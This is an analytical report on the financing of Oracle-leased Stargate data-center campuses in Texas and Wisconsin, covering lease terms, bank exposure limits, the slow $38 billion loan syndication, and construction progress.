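The best public information on Oracle's terms with a Stargate landlord comes from its campus in Michigan. The credit rating agency KBRA rated $14 billion of notes for that site BBB and described the leases as favorable to the landlord. Oracle has few rights to end the leases or reduce its rent, and it can't transfer them to an outside company without the landlord's written consent. Once construction is complete, the landlord has no duty to maintain the premises, including the structure of the building. KBRA didn't expect the leases to contain service-level agreements, which are promises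 about how reliably a data center will run, often with rent reductions if it falls short.

Each of these terms makes the rent more like interest on an Oracle bond. If Oracle could leave after five years, a lender would have to consider who else might rent a gigawatt of space in 2033. If Oracle could withhold rent after a cooling failure, the lender would have to judge Vantage's engineers as well as Oracle's credit. Kohli and colleagues note that large cloud companies often accept triple-net leases, in which the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

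The Vantage leases may differ from the Michigan leases, which were written to support bonds. The Vantage leases first had to satisfy banks making construction loans, and those banks may have accepted different protections. But the Vantage loans will eventually need bond investors or a similar group, and Clifford Chance warns that fixing a lease after the tenant has signed it is much harder than writing it correctly.

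### If the campuses are late, or cost too much

The lenders benefit from rent only once it starts, and in Michigan the start date is fixed in advance, which KBRA calls a "date certain rent commencement". A tenant with such a lease normally has to start paying on that date even if the building isn't ready, so most of the cost of delay falls on the tenant.

If rent at Frontier starts only when Vantage hands over a working building, the project company bears the cost of any delay instead. With the Texas loan fully drawn, it would owe about $126 million in interest for each month without rent. Kohli and colleagues point out that long delays can also give a tenant the right to cancel, in which case the lease the banks relied on might never take effect. The public record doesn't show which arrangement applies to the Vantage campuses.

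It also leaves open who pays if construction goes over budget. A developer can sign a contract with a guaranteed maximum price, so that the builder absorbs most overruns. The budget can include a reserve for unexpected costs, or the owners can promise to add money until the campus is finished. A 10% overrun on a $25 billion project would be $2.5 billion, almost as much as all the equity in Frontier. Without protections like these, the owners might decide the campus wasn't worth more of their money, and the lenders would then have to choose between paying to finish it and taking over a building site.

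Oracle may also have to provide a financial guarantee for the Wisconsin campus's electricity. In May 2026 the state's Public Service Commission tightened a rule requiring very large customers to guarantee what they will owe for power, so that other households and businesses don't pay for a power plant that a data center has abandoned. Oracle said in a sworn statement that it might have to post a letter of credit of more than $7 billion, which could cost more than $100 million a year, according to Stan. Customers rated at least A- are exempt, but Oracle's S&P rating is three steps below that. The commission declined to reopen its decision, and Ziehm reports that Oracle later dropped a lawsuit over the requirement without explanation.

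The guarantee is Oracle's obligation and doesn't add to what Vantage's project company owes, but it can still affect the lenders. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if its customer doesn't, so banks that issue one for Oracle become more exposed to Oracle, and some may already hold pieces of the Vantage loans. A power shortage could also weaken the lease. Clifford Chance says bond investors can't accept a lease that lets the tenant leave, or stop paying without limit, if the grid cuts its power supply.

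### What an empty campus would be worth

If the lease failed, the lenders would have the land, the buildings and whatever power connection came with them. Kohli and colleagues estimate that an AI data center costs $8 million to $14 million per megawatt for the shell, and $21 million to $31 million with servers and chips. The Texas loan comes to $16.6 million for each of the campus's 1,400 megawatts of computing capacity. By that estimate, a buyer could build a similar shell elsewhere for less than the lenders are owed.

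The comparison depends on how one counts megawatts. Using Epoch AI's broader figure of 2,000 megawatts, the debt is $11.6 million per megawatt, which is inside the range. Either way, construction cost is only a rough guide to what a building designed around one company's machines would sell for. Few companies could use a whole gigawatt campus, and a lender selling after Oracle had left would probably do so when demand for such buildings was weak.

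A site with power already connected can be worth more than its buildings cost. Kohli and colleagues identify power, rather than money, as the main limit on building data centers, and say new grid connections often take years. A company that wanted computing capacity quickly might pay a premium for Frontier if the power connection came with the sale. Oracle also has a strong reason to stay once it has moved in, because its chips there should cost about as much as the campus, and moving them would mean finding another building with enough power.

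## Why did banks and investors hesitate?

In September 2025, banks and private credit firms were competing to underwrite data center loans. By January 2026, JPMorgan was finding fewer buyers for pieces of the Stargate debt. Several things could explain this. Lenders may have reached their limits on exposure to Oracle, or come to doubt that Oracle and OpenAI would pay. Too much data center debt may have reached the market at once. The margin of about 2.5 percentage points may have been too low. Or the sale may just have slowed near its end, as Business Insider's source suggested.

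### Room for Oracle

A bank may refuse to lend to a company it considers sound because it has already reached its limit on exposure to that company. By late 2025, lenders could be exposed to Oracle in many ways. Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) reported on November 7 that about 20 banks were providing the loan for another Stargate campus. SMBC, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG, which ran that deal and were about to sell the debt on, had also underwritten part of the Vantage loans. Lenders therefore had $56 billion of loans to consider at roughly the same time, all dependent on Oracle's rent. Vested Finance's *Oracle’s $38 Billion AI Debt Deal Signals the Next Phase* puts the total at $70 billion with the debt planned for Michigan.

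US law limits how much of this debt a bank can hold. The Federal Reserve's *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, caps each of the largest banking groups' exposure to one company and its affiliates at 25% of the group's tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. A committed credit line counts in full even if the borrower hasn't drawn on it. If construction loans are treated the same way, a bank that had promised the Texas project $500 million and paid out $50 million would have used $500 million of its limit.

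It's less obvious whether a loan to Vantage's project company counts as exposure to Oracle, which doesn't own that company. The Fed's rule makes a bank combine its exposures to companies that are "economically interdependent", meaning that the failure of one would cause the failure of the other. One test is whether a company gets at least half its gross revenue from the other. A project company with Oracle as its only tenant would get nearly all its revenue from Oracle once the rent started, so it should meet that test.

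But a bank must make this assessment only when its exposure to a single counterparty exceeds 5% of its tier 1 capital. A bank with several smaller loans to different Oracle landlords might never have to add them up. A separate provision on special purpose vehicles could cover some of these loans, because it requires a bank to count any third party with a contractual duty to provide credit support to the vehicle. Whether an Oracle lease or rent guarantee qualifies would depend on the documents.

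The Code of Federal Regulations' *Lending Limits* (1995) also sets a lower cap for national banks, of 15% of capital and surplus for one borrower. They can lend another 10% against securities or bullion, but not against a data center. A bank must count its loans to separate borrowers together if it expects the same source to repay them and neither borrower has enough other income to repay its loan. It would probably have to count loans for Frontier and Lighthouse together, but it might not have to add a loan to Oracle itself, which could repay it from its large software business.

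Parts of a loan that a bank sells without recourse, meaning the buyer can't recover losses from the bank, don't count toward this cap. Credit default swaps on Oracle wouldn't reduce the total for the Vantage loans, because a swap qualifies only if it covers the legal entity that borrowed the money. Under the Fed's more flexible rule, a qualifying swap on Oracle reduces a bank's exposure to Oracle and adds exposure to whoever sold the swap.

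Many of the lenders were foreign. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, also has a 25% cap, in *Large exposures* (2019). The committee's chapter defining connected companies, in *Large exposures* (2023), gives the example of a property owner and a tenant who pays a significant part of the rent. A bank may have to treat the two as one company unless it shows its supervisor that the owner could find other business in time. That would be easier to show for a row of shops than for a campus that uses a gigawatt of power.

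These legal caps probably didn't stop many lenders. Under the Fed's rule, a bank with $300 billion of tier 1 capital could have $75 billion at risk on Oracle, about twice the whole Vantage package. Banks' own limits are usually much lower. Before finalizing its rule in 2018, the Fed found very few exposures above 5% of tier 1 capital at banks the rule would cover, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Single Counterparty Credit Limits*. The Decoder also describes the limits major banks were reaching in 2026 as internal.

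A bank could reach its own limit on exposure to Oracle without making any large loan. In an invented example, a regional bank has $20 billion of tier 1 capital and limits its exposure to any one BBB-rated company to $1.5 billion. It has given Oracle a credit line and agreed to lend to three data center projects, which have different developers but all have Oracle as their tenant. Another bank then offers it $250 million of a loan for a fourth project with Oracle as the tenant.

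| What the bank would hold | Borrower | Amount | Share of tier 1 capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan for campus A | Project company A | $400 million | 2.0% |
| Loan for campus B | Project company B | $350 million | 1.75% |
| Loan for campus C | Project company C | $300 million | 1.5% |
| Credit line | Oracle | $300 million | 1.5% |
| Loan for campus D (on offer) | Project company D | $250 million | 1.25% |
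| **Total that depends on Oracle** | | **$1.6 billion** | **8.0%** |

Every item is well below the 5% that triggers the Fed's assessment, and the total is less than a third of the legal maximum of $5 billion. But all four loans would be in trouble at once if Oracle stopped paying rent, so the bank's credit committee treats the whole $1.6 billion as Oracle risk. That puts the bank $100 million over its own limit. The bank could take $150 million of the new loan, or none. An extra half a percentage point of interest wouldn't raise that limit.

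The Wall Street Journal described much the same problem in April 2026. According to Benzinga's summary, loans were clogging banks' balance sheets, and some lenders were avoiding projects where Oracle would be the tenant. EMARKETER's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*, which also summarizes the Journal's report, says banks were left with more of the debt than they had expected. The investment bank TD Cowen had already written in January that US banks had pulled back from lending to Oracle-linked projects and that private operators leasing to Oracle were struggling to find financing, according to the trade publication Capacity.

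Banks' internal limits on their exposure to Oracle are the best-supported explanation, though lenders may have overstated how much those limits constrained them. Citing a limit is a polite way to turn down a client, and banks wanted Oracle's other business, such as its February bond sale, which JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and three others managed. Banks also often lower their limit for a company when they lose confidence in it, so some lenders that said they had reached their limit may have been worried about Oracle's credit.

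### Doubts about Oracle and OpenAI

S&P and Moody's already had negative outlooks on Oracle's ratings by September 2025, when lenders were still keen, so those warnings can't explain the change by themselves. More bad news followed. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds that month, and they lost value as investors worried about its growing debt, according to The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026). In November, an investor told Octus that traders were buying credit default swaps on Oracle at two-year highs. In December, Oracle's shares slumped after it reported a jump in data center spending. That month the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, Oracle's largest data center partner, would not back its next project, according to the investment blog Awesome Capital (2025).

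Investors grew warier of Oracle's bonds. On November 10, the bonds due in 2030 traded at 99.25 cents on the dollar and yielded 4.62%, a normal price for a solid company. By the end of January, Bloomberg was comparing Oracle's debt to junk.

Lenders also had to consider Oracle's largest commitment, its contract with OpenAI. Just before the February bond sale, the Journal reported that Nvidia might be backing away from a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. Oracle responded that it was "highly confident" in OpenAI's ability to raise money, according to Axios. The Journal's April report said lenders were cautious partly because Oracle relied on OpenAI and had higher debt and cash burn than its peers.

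Oracle also had much more borrowing to do. Morgan Stanley's analysts told the Journal that Oracle would need over $100 billion more through 2027 and early 2028, on top of the roughly $50 billion it planned to raise in 2026. The Vantage loans fall due around 2029, so their lenders had reason to care how much other debt Oracle would have by then.

Bond investors accepted these risks for a higher yield. Orders for Oracle's $18 billion bond sale in September peaked at nearly $88 billion, and the 40-year portion paid 1.37 percentage points more than Treasuries, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025). In February, orders for a $25 billion sale peaked at $126 billion, and the 40-year portion paid 1.95 points more than Treasuries. Orders were about five times the amount on offer in both sales, but they exaggerate demand because investors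 often ask for more than they want, expecting to receive only part of it. Even so, Oracle sold more debt in February than in September by paying an extra 0.58 points a year on the 40-year portion.

Oracle's shareholders were harder to convince than its bond investors. IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle’s market access* (2026) called the February order book the largest ever for a corporate bond, but Oracle's shares fell to a nine-month low. Both reactions make sense because issuing new shares dilutes existing owners while making lenders safer.

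### Too much of the same debt

Even lenders comfortable with Oracle may have had too many data center loans to choose from. Companies struck at least $175 billion of data center credit deals in the US between the start of 2025 and December 12, according to Callanan and Seligson (2025), in *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy*. The $56 billion of loans for Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico equals almost a third of that.

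Technology companies were also borrowing in their own names. They issued $157 billion of public bonds in the US in the first nine months of 2025, up 70% from a year earlier, according to the law firm White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle borrowed about $93 billion in the US investment-grade market over the full year, or 6% of all such debt. These two totals overlap. JPMorgan expected about $300 billion a year of AI and data center deals for the next five years.

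Scott Wilcoxen, who runs JPMorgan's investment banking for digital infrastructure, told Callanan and Seligson that the deals had become too large for any single part of the bond market to absorb. "It's going to take all of them," he said, referring to securities backed by property, those backed by other assets such as rents, and privately placed project bonds. He also called the amount of money investors wanted to put into these deals "extraordinary", which suggests that the market had not run out of buyers.

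Other evidence also points against a general shortage of money. Some developers were asking lenders for more than the full cost of construction, and one asked for 150%. These were only requests, but borrowers wouldn't usually ask for that much if lenders were scarce. In October, the bitcoin miner TeraWulf issued a bond for a New York data center at a yield of 7.75%, and Google was to guarantee the bond. By November 10, investors had bid it up to 103.49 cents on the dollar. Bloomberg's *Global Bond Sales Reach $1 Trillion at Their Fastest Pace Ever* (2026) reported that worldwide bond sales had passed $1 trillion on February 2, days earlier than in 2024 or 2025. But governments accounted for over 40% of those sales, so the total is weak evidence of demand for debt on unfinished data centers.

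The surplus of debt was probably in the smaller market for bank loans to single projects. A banker who knew Oracle's financing well said that lenders had approached practically every project finance bank but that "the number of banks is limited", according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's *Scared of being borrowed! Banks are eager to find a "buyer"* (2026). In this market, it's hard to separate the effect of too much debt from the effect of exposure limits, because loans for projects with different tenants would also have taken up the banks' total lending capacity, while several loans with Oracle as the tenant used up their limits for Oracle as well.

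### Was the margin too thin?

The banks had set a margin of about 2.5 points over SOFR in the autumn, before Oracle's debt came under so much pressure. By late January, that margin looked low. TD Cowen found that newer Oracle-related projects, whose loans banks had not yet sold to investors, were paying 3 to 4.5 points over SOFR. A buyer with $100 million to lend could earn an extra $500,000 to $2 million a year by waiting for one of the newer loans.

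A loan loses value when investors can earn more elsewhere. For example, if SOFR is 4%, a fully drawn loan that pays 2.5 percentage points over SOFR, with all principal due in four years, is worth about 98.3 cents on the dollar when similar loans pay 3 points over SOFR. It is worth about 93.4 cents when they pay 4.5 points over. At those prices, the banks would lose about $17 million or $66 million on every $1 billion they sold.

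Some buyers compared the Vantage and New Mexico loans with debt that might be offered later. A senior project finance banker told Wallstreetcn that the big question was whether investors would want this debt if "higher-yielding products" might arrive two weeks later. An investor said that to close deals, the banks had needed to offer higher rates than they expected.

Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree Capital, had raised a similar objection to 30-year bonds from Meta and Alphabet, which paid a percentage point or less over Treasuries. In his December 2025 memo *Is It a Bubble*, he asked whether it was prudent to "accept 30 years of technological uncertainty" for so little extra yield. The Vantage loans paid more and lasted four years, so his objection doesn't apply directly to them.

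The memo's more general advice fits the Vantage loans better. Marks wrote that the safety of lending to AI projects depends on the share of debt in the funding, the quality of the assets or cash flows behind it, the borrower's other sources of cash, and the lender's margin of safety. The Vantage loans look weak on the share of debt, since lenders are funding almost nine-tenths of the Texas campus, and on other sources of cash, since the project companies have little income besides Oracle's rent.

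The memo also quotes Bob O'Leary, Oaktree's co-chief executive, who argued that lenders are badly placed to profit from a technology race because they earn only interest on the winners, which doesn't cover their losses on the losers. If a lender earned a margin of 2.5 points a year and lost 40 cents on the dollar on one loan, it would need the full four-year margin on four other loans of the same size to make up the loss. Neither Marks nor O'Leary ruled out lending altogether, and Oaktree had made a few data center investments.

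Other lenders still liked the debt. A banker told Octus in November that the market was generally supportive and that Oracle was a strong tenant "from a real estate perspective". Property lenders look for a long lease with an investment-grade company, and these loans had one. With SOFR at 4%, a Vantage loan would yield about 6.5%, compared with 4.62% on Oracle's 2030 bonds that month. The comparison isn't exact, because the loan's rate floats and the bonds' rate is fixed. But a lender who trusted Oracle to pay would have earned almost two percentage points more a year for accepting construction and refinancing risk, with the campus as collateral.

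### The slow end of a large sale

The least worrying explanation is that sales usually slow once the most likely buyers have committed. The timing may also have hurt. If the wider sale opened in late November or December, as the investor cited by Octus expected, it coincided with the year-end holidays, when many lenders make few new commitments.

This could explain a slow few weeks, but not why newer Oracle-linked projects had to pay higher margins, or why some lenders were avoiding Oracle altogether by April. It is also hard to reconcile with Wallstreetcn's February 4 report that the banks were still marketing the $38 billion package. The person who told Business Insider in January that the sale was almost finished may have been too optimistic.

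### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations lead to the same visible results: fewer buyers, higher margins on new loans, and banks holding more debt than they planned. They differ in whether a higher yield would have attracted more buyers and whether the same lenders would have financed a campus with another tenant.

| Main cause | Effect of a higher yield | Demand if the tenant weren't Oracle |
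|---|---|---|
| Exposure limits | Attracts funds and insurers, but not banks already at their limit | Strong |
| Doubts about Oracle | Attracts buyers if the yield is high enough | Strong |
| Too much data center debt | Attracts some buyers | Still weak |
| Thin margin | Attracts buyers quickly | Weak unless the loan pays more |
| Slow end of the sale | Makes little difference | No different |

According to the Journal, lenders' reluctance to take on Oracle pushed developers such as Crusoe to work with Microsoft instead. Changing tenants wouldn't have helped much if banks had simply wanted no more data center debt, so exposure limits and doubts about Oracle are more likely reasons for their reluctance. A general surplus of that debt would still have made them more selective.

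The February bond sale doesn't show which of those two explanations is right, even though bond funds don't face a bank's lending limits, because Oracle had changed several things at once. It was also raising equity, which made it a safer borrower, and offering a higher yield than in September. It also said it didn't expect to sell more bonds in 2026, when some investors had been expecting $40 billion to $60 billion of debt. Mark Clegg, a trader at Allspring Global Investments, told Bloomberg that the market had feared "heavy supply for the next few quarters" and that the fear had now gone. The sale is therefore consistent with worries about Oracle's credit, the amount of debt or the yield, as well as with limits at the banks.

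Different buyers probably held back for different reasons. Banks that already had several Oracle loans had little room under their lending limits for another. Insurers and credit funds mostly had room but could wait for a better return. The underwriting banks seem to have understood this, because they obtained investment-grade ratings for the unfinished campuses, which let them approach insurers and pension funds that usually avoid construction debt. Doubts about Oracle made both problems worse, since they gave banks a reason to keep their limits low and funds a reason to demand higher returns.

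Private information about which lenders declined, and how much Oracle exposure each already had, would help explain the hesitation. If those with no exposure were as reluctant as the rest, exposure limits can't have been the main problem. It would also help to know how each group responded to better terms. The banks later offered buyers a 1% fee, worth about 0.3 points a year over a fully drawn four-year loan. That would bring the return to roughly 2.8 points over SOFR, still below the return on the newer Oracle projects. The fee might persuade an undecided fund, but it wouldn't help a bank that had already reached its limit.

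## Was the debt sold in the end, and were the campuses built?

JPMorgan and MUFG found buyers for nearly all the debt they were offering, but the sale ran until at least mid-April 2026. Lenders had expected to commit in December 2025 and January 2026. Some banks ended up holding more of the debt than they had planned. Work on both campuses continued throughout, and neither is due to be finished before 2028.

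### From October to April

Just before the banks opened the sale, Bloomberg's *CREDIT DAYBOOK AMERICAS* (2025) described it as the largest AI infrastructure debt deal to come to market so far. Business Insider's January report came out in the last weeks the lenders had originally scheduled for the sale, which fits the source's remark about the tail end. But Wallstreetcn reported that the banks were still urgently looking for buyers on February 4.

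In mid-April, JPMorgan and MUFG had less than $1 billion of the debt left to sell, according to AllMind's *JPMorgan, MUFG near completion of Oracle’s $38 billion data center loan*, a short summary of that month's reporting. More than twenty banks and other investors had joined by then. In its commentary, AllMind calls the sale a "distribution failure", which is hard to reconcile with under 3% of the package being unsold.

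The original banks could still have held more debt than they wanted when only $1 billion remained on offer, because a bank that gives up on selling part of its share stops offering it. If thirteen newcomers had joined the seven banks known from October and each had taken $1 billion, a generous estimate, the seven would still have held about $24 billion, or $3.4 billion each. The actual split is private.

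### The 1% fee and the search for new buyers

The banks offered lenders an upfront fee of 1%. A lender taking a $100 million share would receive $1 million, about as much as it would earn from the loan's margin in five months. Spread evenly over four years, the fee is worth a quarter of a percentage point a year, or closer to 0.3 points after accounting for the lender receiving it all on the first day.

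The fee could be worth more than that on a loan paid out in stages, because banks usually calculate an upfront fee on the whole commitment, including money the borrower hasn't drawn yet. If Vantage drew the loan evenly over three years and then owed the full amount for the fourth, a lender with a $100 million share would have an average of $62.5 million outstanding. The same $1 million fee would add about 0.4 points a year to its return on the money it had lent. The annual benefit would shrink if Vantage used both extensions and kept the loan for six years.

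Upfront fees are normal in loan sales, so this one doesn't prove distress. On $25 billion of sales, the fee would be $250 million, which the banks would normally pay out of their own underwriting fees.

The banks also looked beyond the usual project finance lenders, to insurers, infrastructure funds and lenders in Asia. These lenders mostly had room for more Oracle debt, but the loans didn't suit all of them. Insurers tend to dislike paying out a loan in stages, and infrastructure funds often want a higher return than 2.5 percentage points over SOFR. An Asian bank could take the loan largely unchanged, and the two Japanese banks among the underwriters, MUFG and SMBC, were well placed to find such a bank.

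### Sales below par

In early May the Financial Times reported that some banks had been trying to sell portions of the loans at a discount to non-bank lenders. Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* (2026), MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* and The Decoder all repeated the claim from that report, so they count as one source. None of the three gives a price or mentions a completed sale.

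An upfront fee works much like a discount, since a lender that receives 1% at the start has in effect paid 99 cents on the dollar for its share. The discounts reported in May were presumably larger than 1%.

These offers don't contradict the April figure. According to MT Newswires, the banks wanted to cut their exposure to large individual borrowers and make room for new lending. A bank could still want this after the main sale was almost finished, because it would be selling part of the debt it had kept rather than the last $1 billion. Banks were also considering risk transfers, and by November an unnamed seller was offering about $500 million of data center loans, according to Ehsan (2026) in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*.

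A price of 89 to 91 cents on the dollar also circulated in September, but it was for the New Mexico loan, according to *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, a Chinese-language article by 高. A similar price for the whole $38 billion would mean a paper loss of around $4 billion. But no such quote is public for the Texas and Wisconsin loans, and most of the buyers in that sale had committed before S&P cut Oracle's rating in July. The same article cites the Financial Times as saying that banks had been forced to keep more Oracle-related debt than they had planned.

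### Had the debt really gone unsold for six months?

In October 2026 the package seemed to be back on the market. SnipVote is a site where readers choose between two AI-written summaries of a story. In its *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026), one summary described the $38 billion as having "sat undistributed for six months", and the other said that banks had been unable to distribute it for more than six months.

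This is almost certainly the May story again. The Financial Times had reported that the banks had *spent* more than six months distributing the debt. Six months from late October 2025 is late April 2026, just before that report appeared. By mid-October 2026, nearly a year had passed. The item gives Oracle's rating as BBB-, which S&P assigned only in July, so somebody seems to have updated the rating but not the six-month figure.

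The wording also changed the meaning. A bank can spend six months selling a loan and sell nearly all of it in that time, as the April figure suggests happened, but "undistributed" implies that it sold none. The April account is the better guide to the outcome because it gives a specific amount left over. The May account is more useful as evidence that some banks were unhappy with what they still held.

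### Did the loans close?

A loan of this kind has two closings. At financial close, the borrower and the first lenders have signed the documents and met the conditions for paying out money. The close of syndication comes later, when the lead banks stop selling parts of the loan and the lenders' shares are settled. AllMind's headline about a loan nearing "completion" most likely refers to the close of syndication.

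The financing had probably closed by January, when Business Insider's source called both projects fully financed. A later Bloomberg story on the Michigan campus, reprinted by The Edge Singapore, referred to the $38 billion as a debt package that banks had already "assembled". The building work also suggests that the financing had closed. Owners often have to spend their own money before lenders pay out, but Vantage's investors had put in too little to fund construction on this scale for long.

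The dates of both closings and the final terms haven't been made public. Vantage is a private company, and a loan sold to banks and institutions doesn't need the public filings that a listed bond would. The only reported terms are those from the autumn of 2025, plus the fee. It isn't known whether the banks raised the margin when demand proved weak. An increase of half a percentage point on $38 billion would cost Vantage an extra $190 million a year.

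### Frontier, the Texas campus

Vantage Data Centers had already begun building the Frontier campus in Shackelford County in August 2025 and planned to deliver the first of its ten buildings in the second half of 2026. On November 20, 2026, six weeks before the end of that period, Oracle said that regulators had fully permitted the site. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* also reports that construction at the Abilene campus was close to completion. The two campuses are easy to confuse because Frontier has an Abilene postal address.

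Construction can start before a campus has every approval, so full permits are good news for the lenders. They don't show that a building is ready or has power. Oracle also said the handover of racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips was on track for the coming weeks, but it isn't clear from the article which campus would receive them.

The table gives some idea of the later stages. It shows the dates and costs that Vantage's representative filed with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation for data center buildings 7 and 8 and an office building.

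| Frontier building | Planned start | Planned completion | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center 7 | November 13, 2026 | April 17, 2028 | $1.15 billion |
| Data center 8 | September 4, 2026 | April 18, 2028 | $965 million |
| Office | June 1, 2026 | July 1, 2027 | $74 million |

All three have the status "Project Registered", so the dates are plans rather than records of completed work. The register likely contains at least one mistake, since it lists the $74 million office at more than 1.5 million square feet, about four times the size of either data center.

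Still, the filings fit the original plan. Buildings 7 and 8 average about 371,000 square feet, almost exactly a tenth of the 3.7 million that Vantage announced for the campus, so there is no sign that it shrank the buildings to save money. Completion in April 2028 would leave eight months before the whole campus is due. The planned building times are 17 to 19 months. If the first building took as long and work on it began in August 2025, it would be ready between January and March 2027, slightly late, though work may have started earlier or gone faster.

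In November, Texas elected Gina Hinojosa governor. During the campaign, she had pledged an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passed protections for residents, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). In July, she had called more narrowly for a ban on new approvals. *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (600 WREC, 2026) also describes a pause on new projects, lasting until the legislature meets in January. That can't be quite right, because the legislature convenes about a week before a new governor takes office. A pause that waited for new laws would probably last for months.

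A ban on new approvals shouldn't stop a campus that already has its permits, and according to the filed dates, Vantage would have started buildings 7 and 8 before Hinojosa took office. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* puts active data center construction in Texas at nearly $90 billion and assumes that a moratorium on approvals would have little effect on it. The broader campaign wording is more worrying for lenders, since a halt to "data centers" could include ones under construction. Parts of Hinojosa's program unrelated to permits are also more worrying. Ending tax subsidies, for example, could raise costs at a campus that is still allowed to build.

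### Lighthouse, the Wisconsin campus

In October 2025 the partners announced that construction at Port Washington would begin soon (DigitalBridge, 2025). A week later Vantage Data Centers (2025) said the project would need more than 4,000 construction workers at its peak, over a three-year period.

By the following autumn, the Port Washington campus was a very large building site. *Port Washington residents get first look inside Wisconsin's $15-billion Vantage data center* (Campos, 2026) covered the residents' first visit in September. In November, *Port Washington's $15M AI Data Center* (Focal News, 2026), whose headline should say billion, reported a workforce of 3,500 a day on the 672-acre site. If all of them were already at work, Vantage had reached almost nine-tenths of its planned peak workforce after about a year.

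The electricity supply caused more visible trouble than the loan did. Oracle sued over the guarantee Wisconsin required for its power costs. At the end of July 2026, the local utility, We Energies, told investors that the campus remained on schedule despite the lawsuit, according to Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies says Oracle dispute won't derail Port Washington data center* (2026). The chief executive of its parent company also expected Oracle to meet the rules, according to the headline of Kaeding's *WEC CEO Says Oracle Will Meet Tough Data Center Finance Rules* (2026). We Energies has an incentive to be optimistic because it hopes to sell a gigawatt of power, but it also has to tell its investors the truth, and Oracle later dropped the lawsuit.

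In October, We Energies proposed letting Oracle draw electricity from the Point Beach nuclear plant. The utility argued that this could save its other customers millions in fuel costs, according to Kiefer (2026), in *We Energies strikes deal to power Oracle data center with nuclear energy*. The proposal would help settle the campus's long-term power source, but it doesn't show that any building there was already receiving power. Completion was planned for 2028, so the buildings didn't necessarily need power yet.

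Local opposition has been fierce. *Wisconsin versus AI Goliath Part II* (Lansing, 2026) describes arrests at city council meetings, an attempt to recall an official, and a landslide vote for a referendum on tax benefits, which residents drafted in response to the data center. Lansing drove past the construction site, so the protests had not stopped the work by late August. The developers evidently thought they still had people to win over, because they held an open house in September (Kraemer, 2026, *Port Washington data center, companies host community conversation*) and were advertising across southeastern Wisconsin by mid-October (Gaul, 2026, *Residents weigh benefits and concerns as Project Lighthouse data center ads hit*).

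### Did the slow sale delay construction?

The slow sale of the debt probably didn't delay the campuses. The banks had underwritten the loans, so a slow sale could have caused a delay only if they had broken that commitment or found grounds to refuse a payment, and there is no report that they did either. Contractors who aren't being paid usually leave quickly, so the workforce at Port Washington in November suggests that Vantage was paying them.

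The evidence of construction is stronger for Wisconsin than for Texas. Journalists and residents have been to the Port Washington site, and the utility that has to serve it gave investors its view of the schedule. For Frontier, the Texas campus, the late-2026 evidence is mostly Oracle's statement and planned dates. Benzinga reported in April that Oracle said its projects were on schedule, but Oracle was then under pressure to reassure lenders, and in November it was reassuring shareholders.

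If Frontier's first building is late, the loan sale won't be the obvious cause. Equipment, power connections and labor can all delay a campus this size. EMARKETER also cites local opposition as a cause of delay, and notes that slower projects cost more and that lenders are most exposed during construction. The slow sale therefore posed less risk to construction than a construction delay poses to a bank left holding more of the debt than it wanted.

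## How did lenders treat Oracle's other projects?

The $38 billion debt sale for the Texas and Wisconsin campuses was slow but nearly finished. Lenders treated Oracle's other campuses very differently. In 2025 JPMorgan underwrote the Abilene loans alone. US banks stepped back from financing the Michigan campus, and the bond investor Pimco bought most of its debt. About twenty banks lent $18 billion for the New Mexico campus, then couldn't sell as much of the loan as they wanted. By September 2026 some of them were quoting it at around 90 cents on the dollar.

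### Abilene: one site, two tenants

The larger of JPMorgan's two Abilene loans provided $7.1 billion for the second phase of the campus, six buildings on which work began in March 2025. CoStar's *First Stargate data center project lands $7.1 billion construction loan* identifies the borrower as a joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and a smaller firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure. The two loans totaled $9.6 billion, so the loan for the first phase's two buildings must have been about $2.5 billion.

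JPMorgan says it was the sole underwriter of both loans, while CoStar says it led a group of lenders. Both can be right, because a bank can commit to the whole sum and bring in other lenders afterwards. JPMorgan was willing to carry the full risk at the start, whereas at least seven banks shared the risk on the Vantage loans a few months later.

The Abilene lenders also had more protection. CoStar puts the joint venture at $15 billion. If that was the cost of the campus, the loans covered 64% of it, and the campus could lose more than a third of its value before the lenders lost anything. Frontier, the Vantage campus in Texas, could lose only about 12% before its lenders did. Timing also helped at Abilene, because JPMorgan agreed to the $7.1 billion loan before S&P put a negative outlook on Oracle's rating in July 2025, and few lenders then held much debt that depended on Oracle's rent.

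Lenders had changed their minds about Oracle by the time Crusoe was looking for a tenant for an extension of the Abilene site. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that they balked at Oracle as the tenant, and the extension went to Microsoft, which has one of the highest credit ratings of any company. Crusoe was offering the same kind of building in the same place, so the lenders can't have been objecting to the developer or the site.

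That makes the extension the clearest test of Oracle's effect on lenders, though the account comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources. Crusoe may also have had other reasons to prefer Microsoft, and the terms of the Microsoft deal aren't public.

### Michigan: Pimco instead of the banks

The campus in Saline Township, Michigan, took much longer to finance. Blue Owl had invested in Abilene and New Mexico, but the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the firm would not back the Michigan project. In the months of talks that followed, lenders wanted tighter lease terms, and the lease that the rating agency KBRA described is strict.

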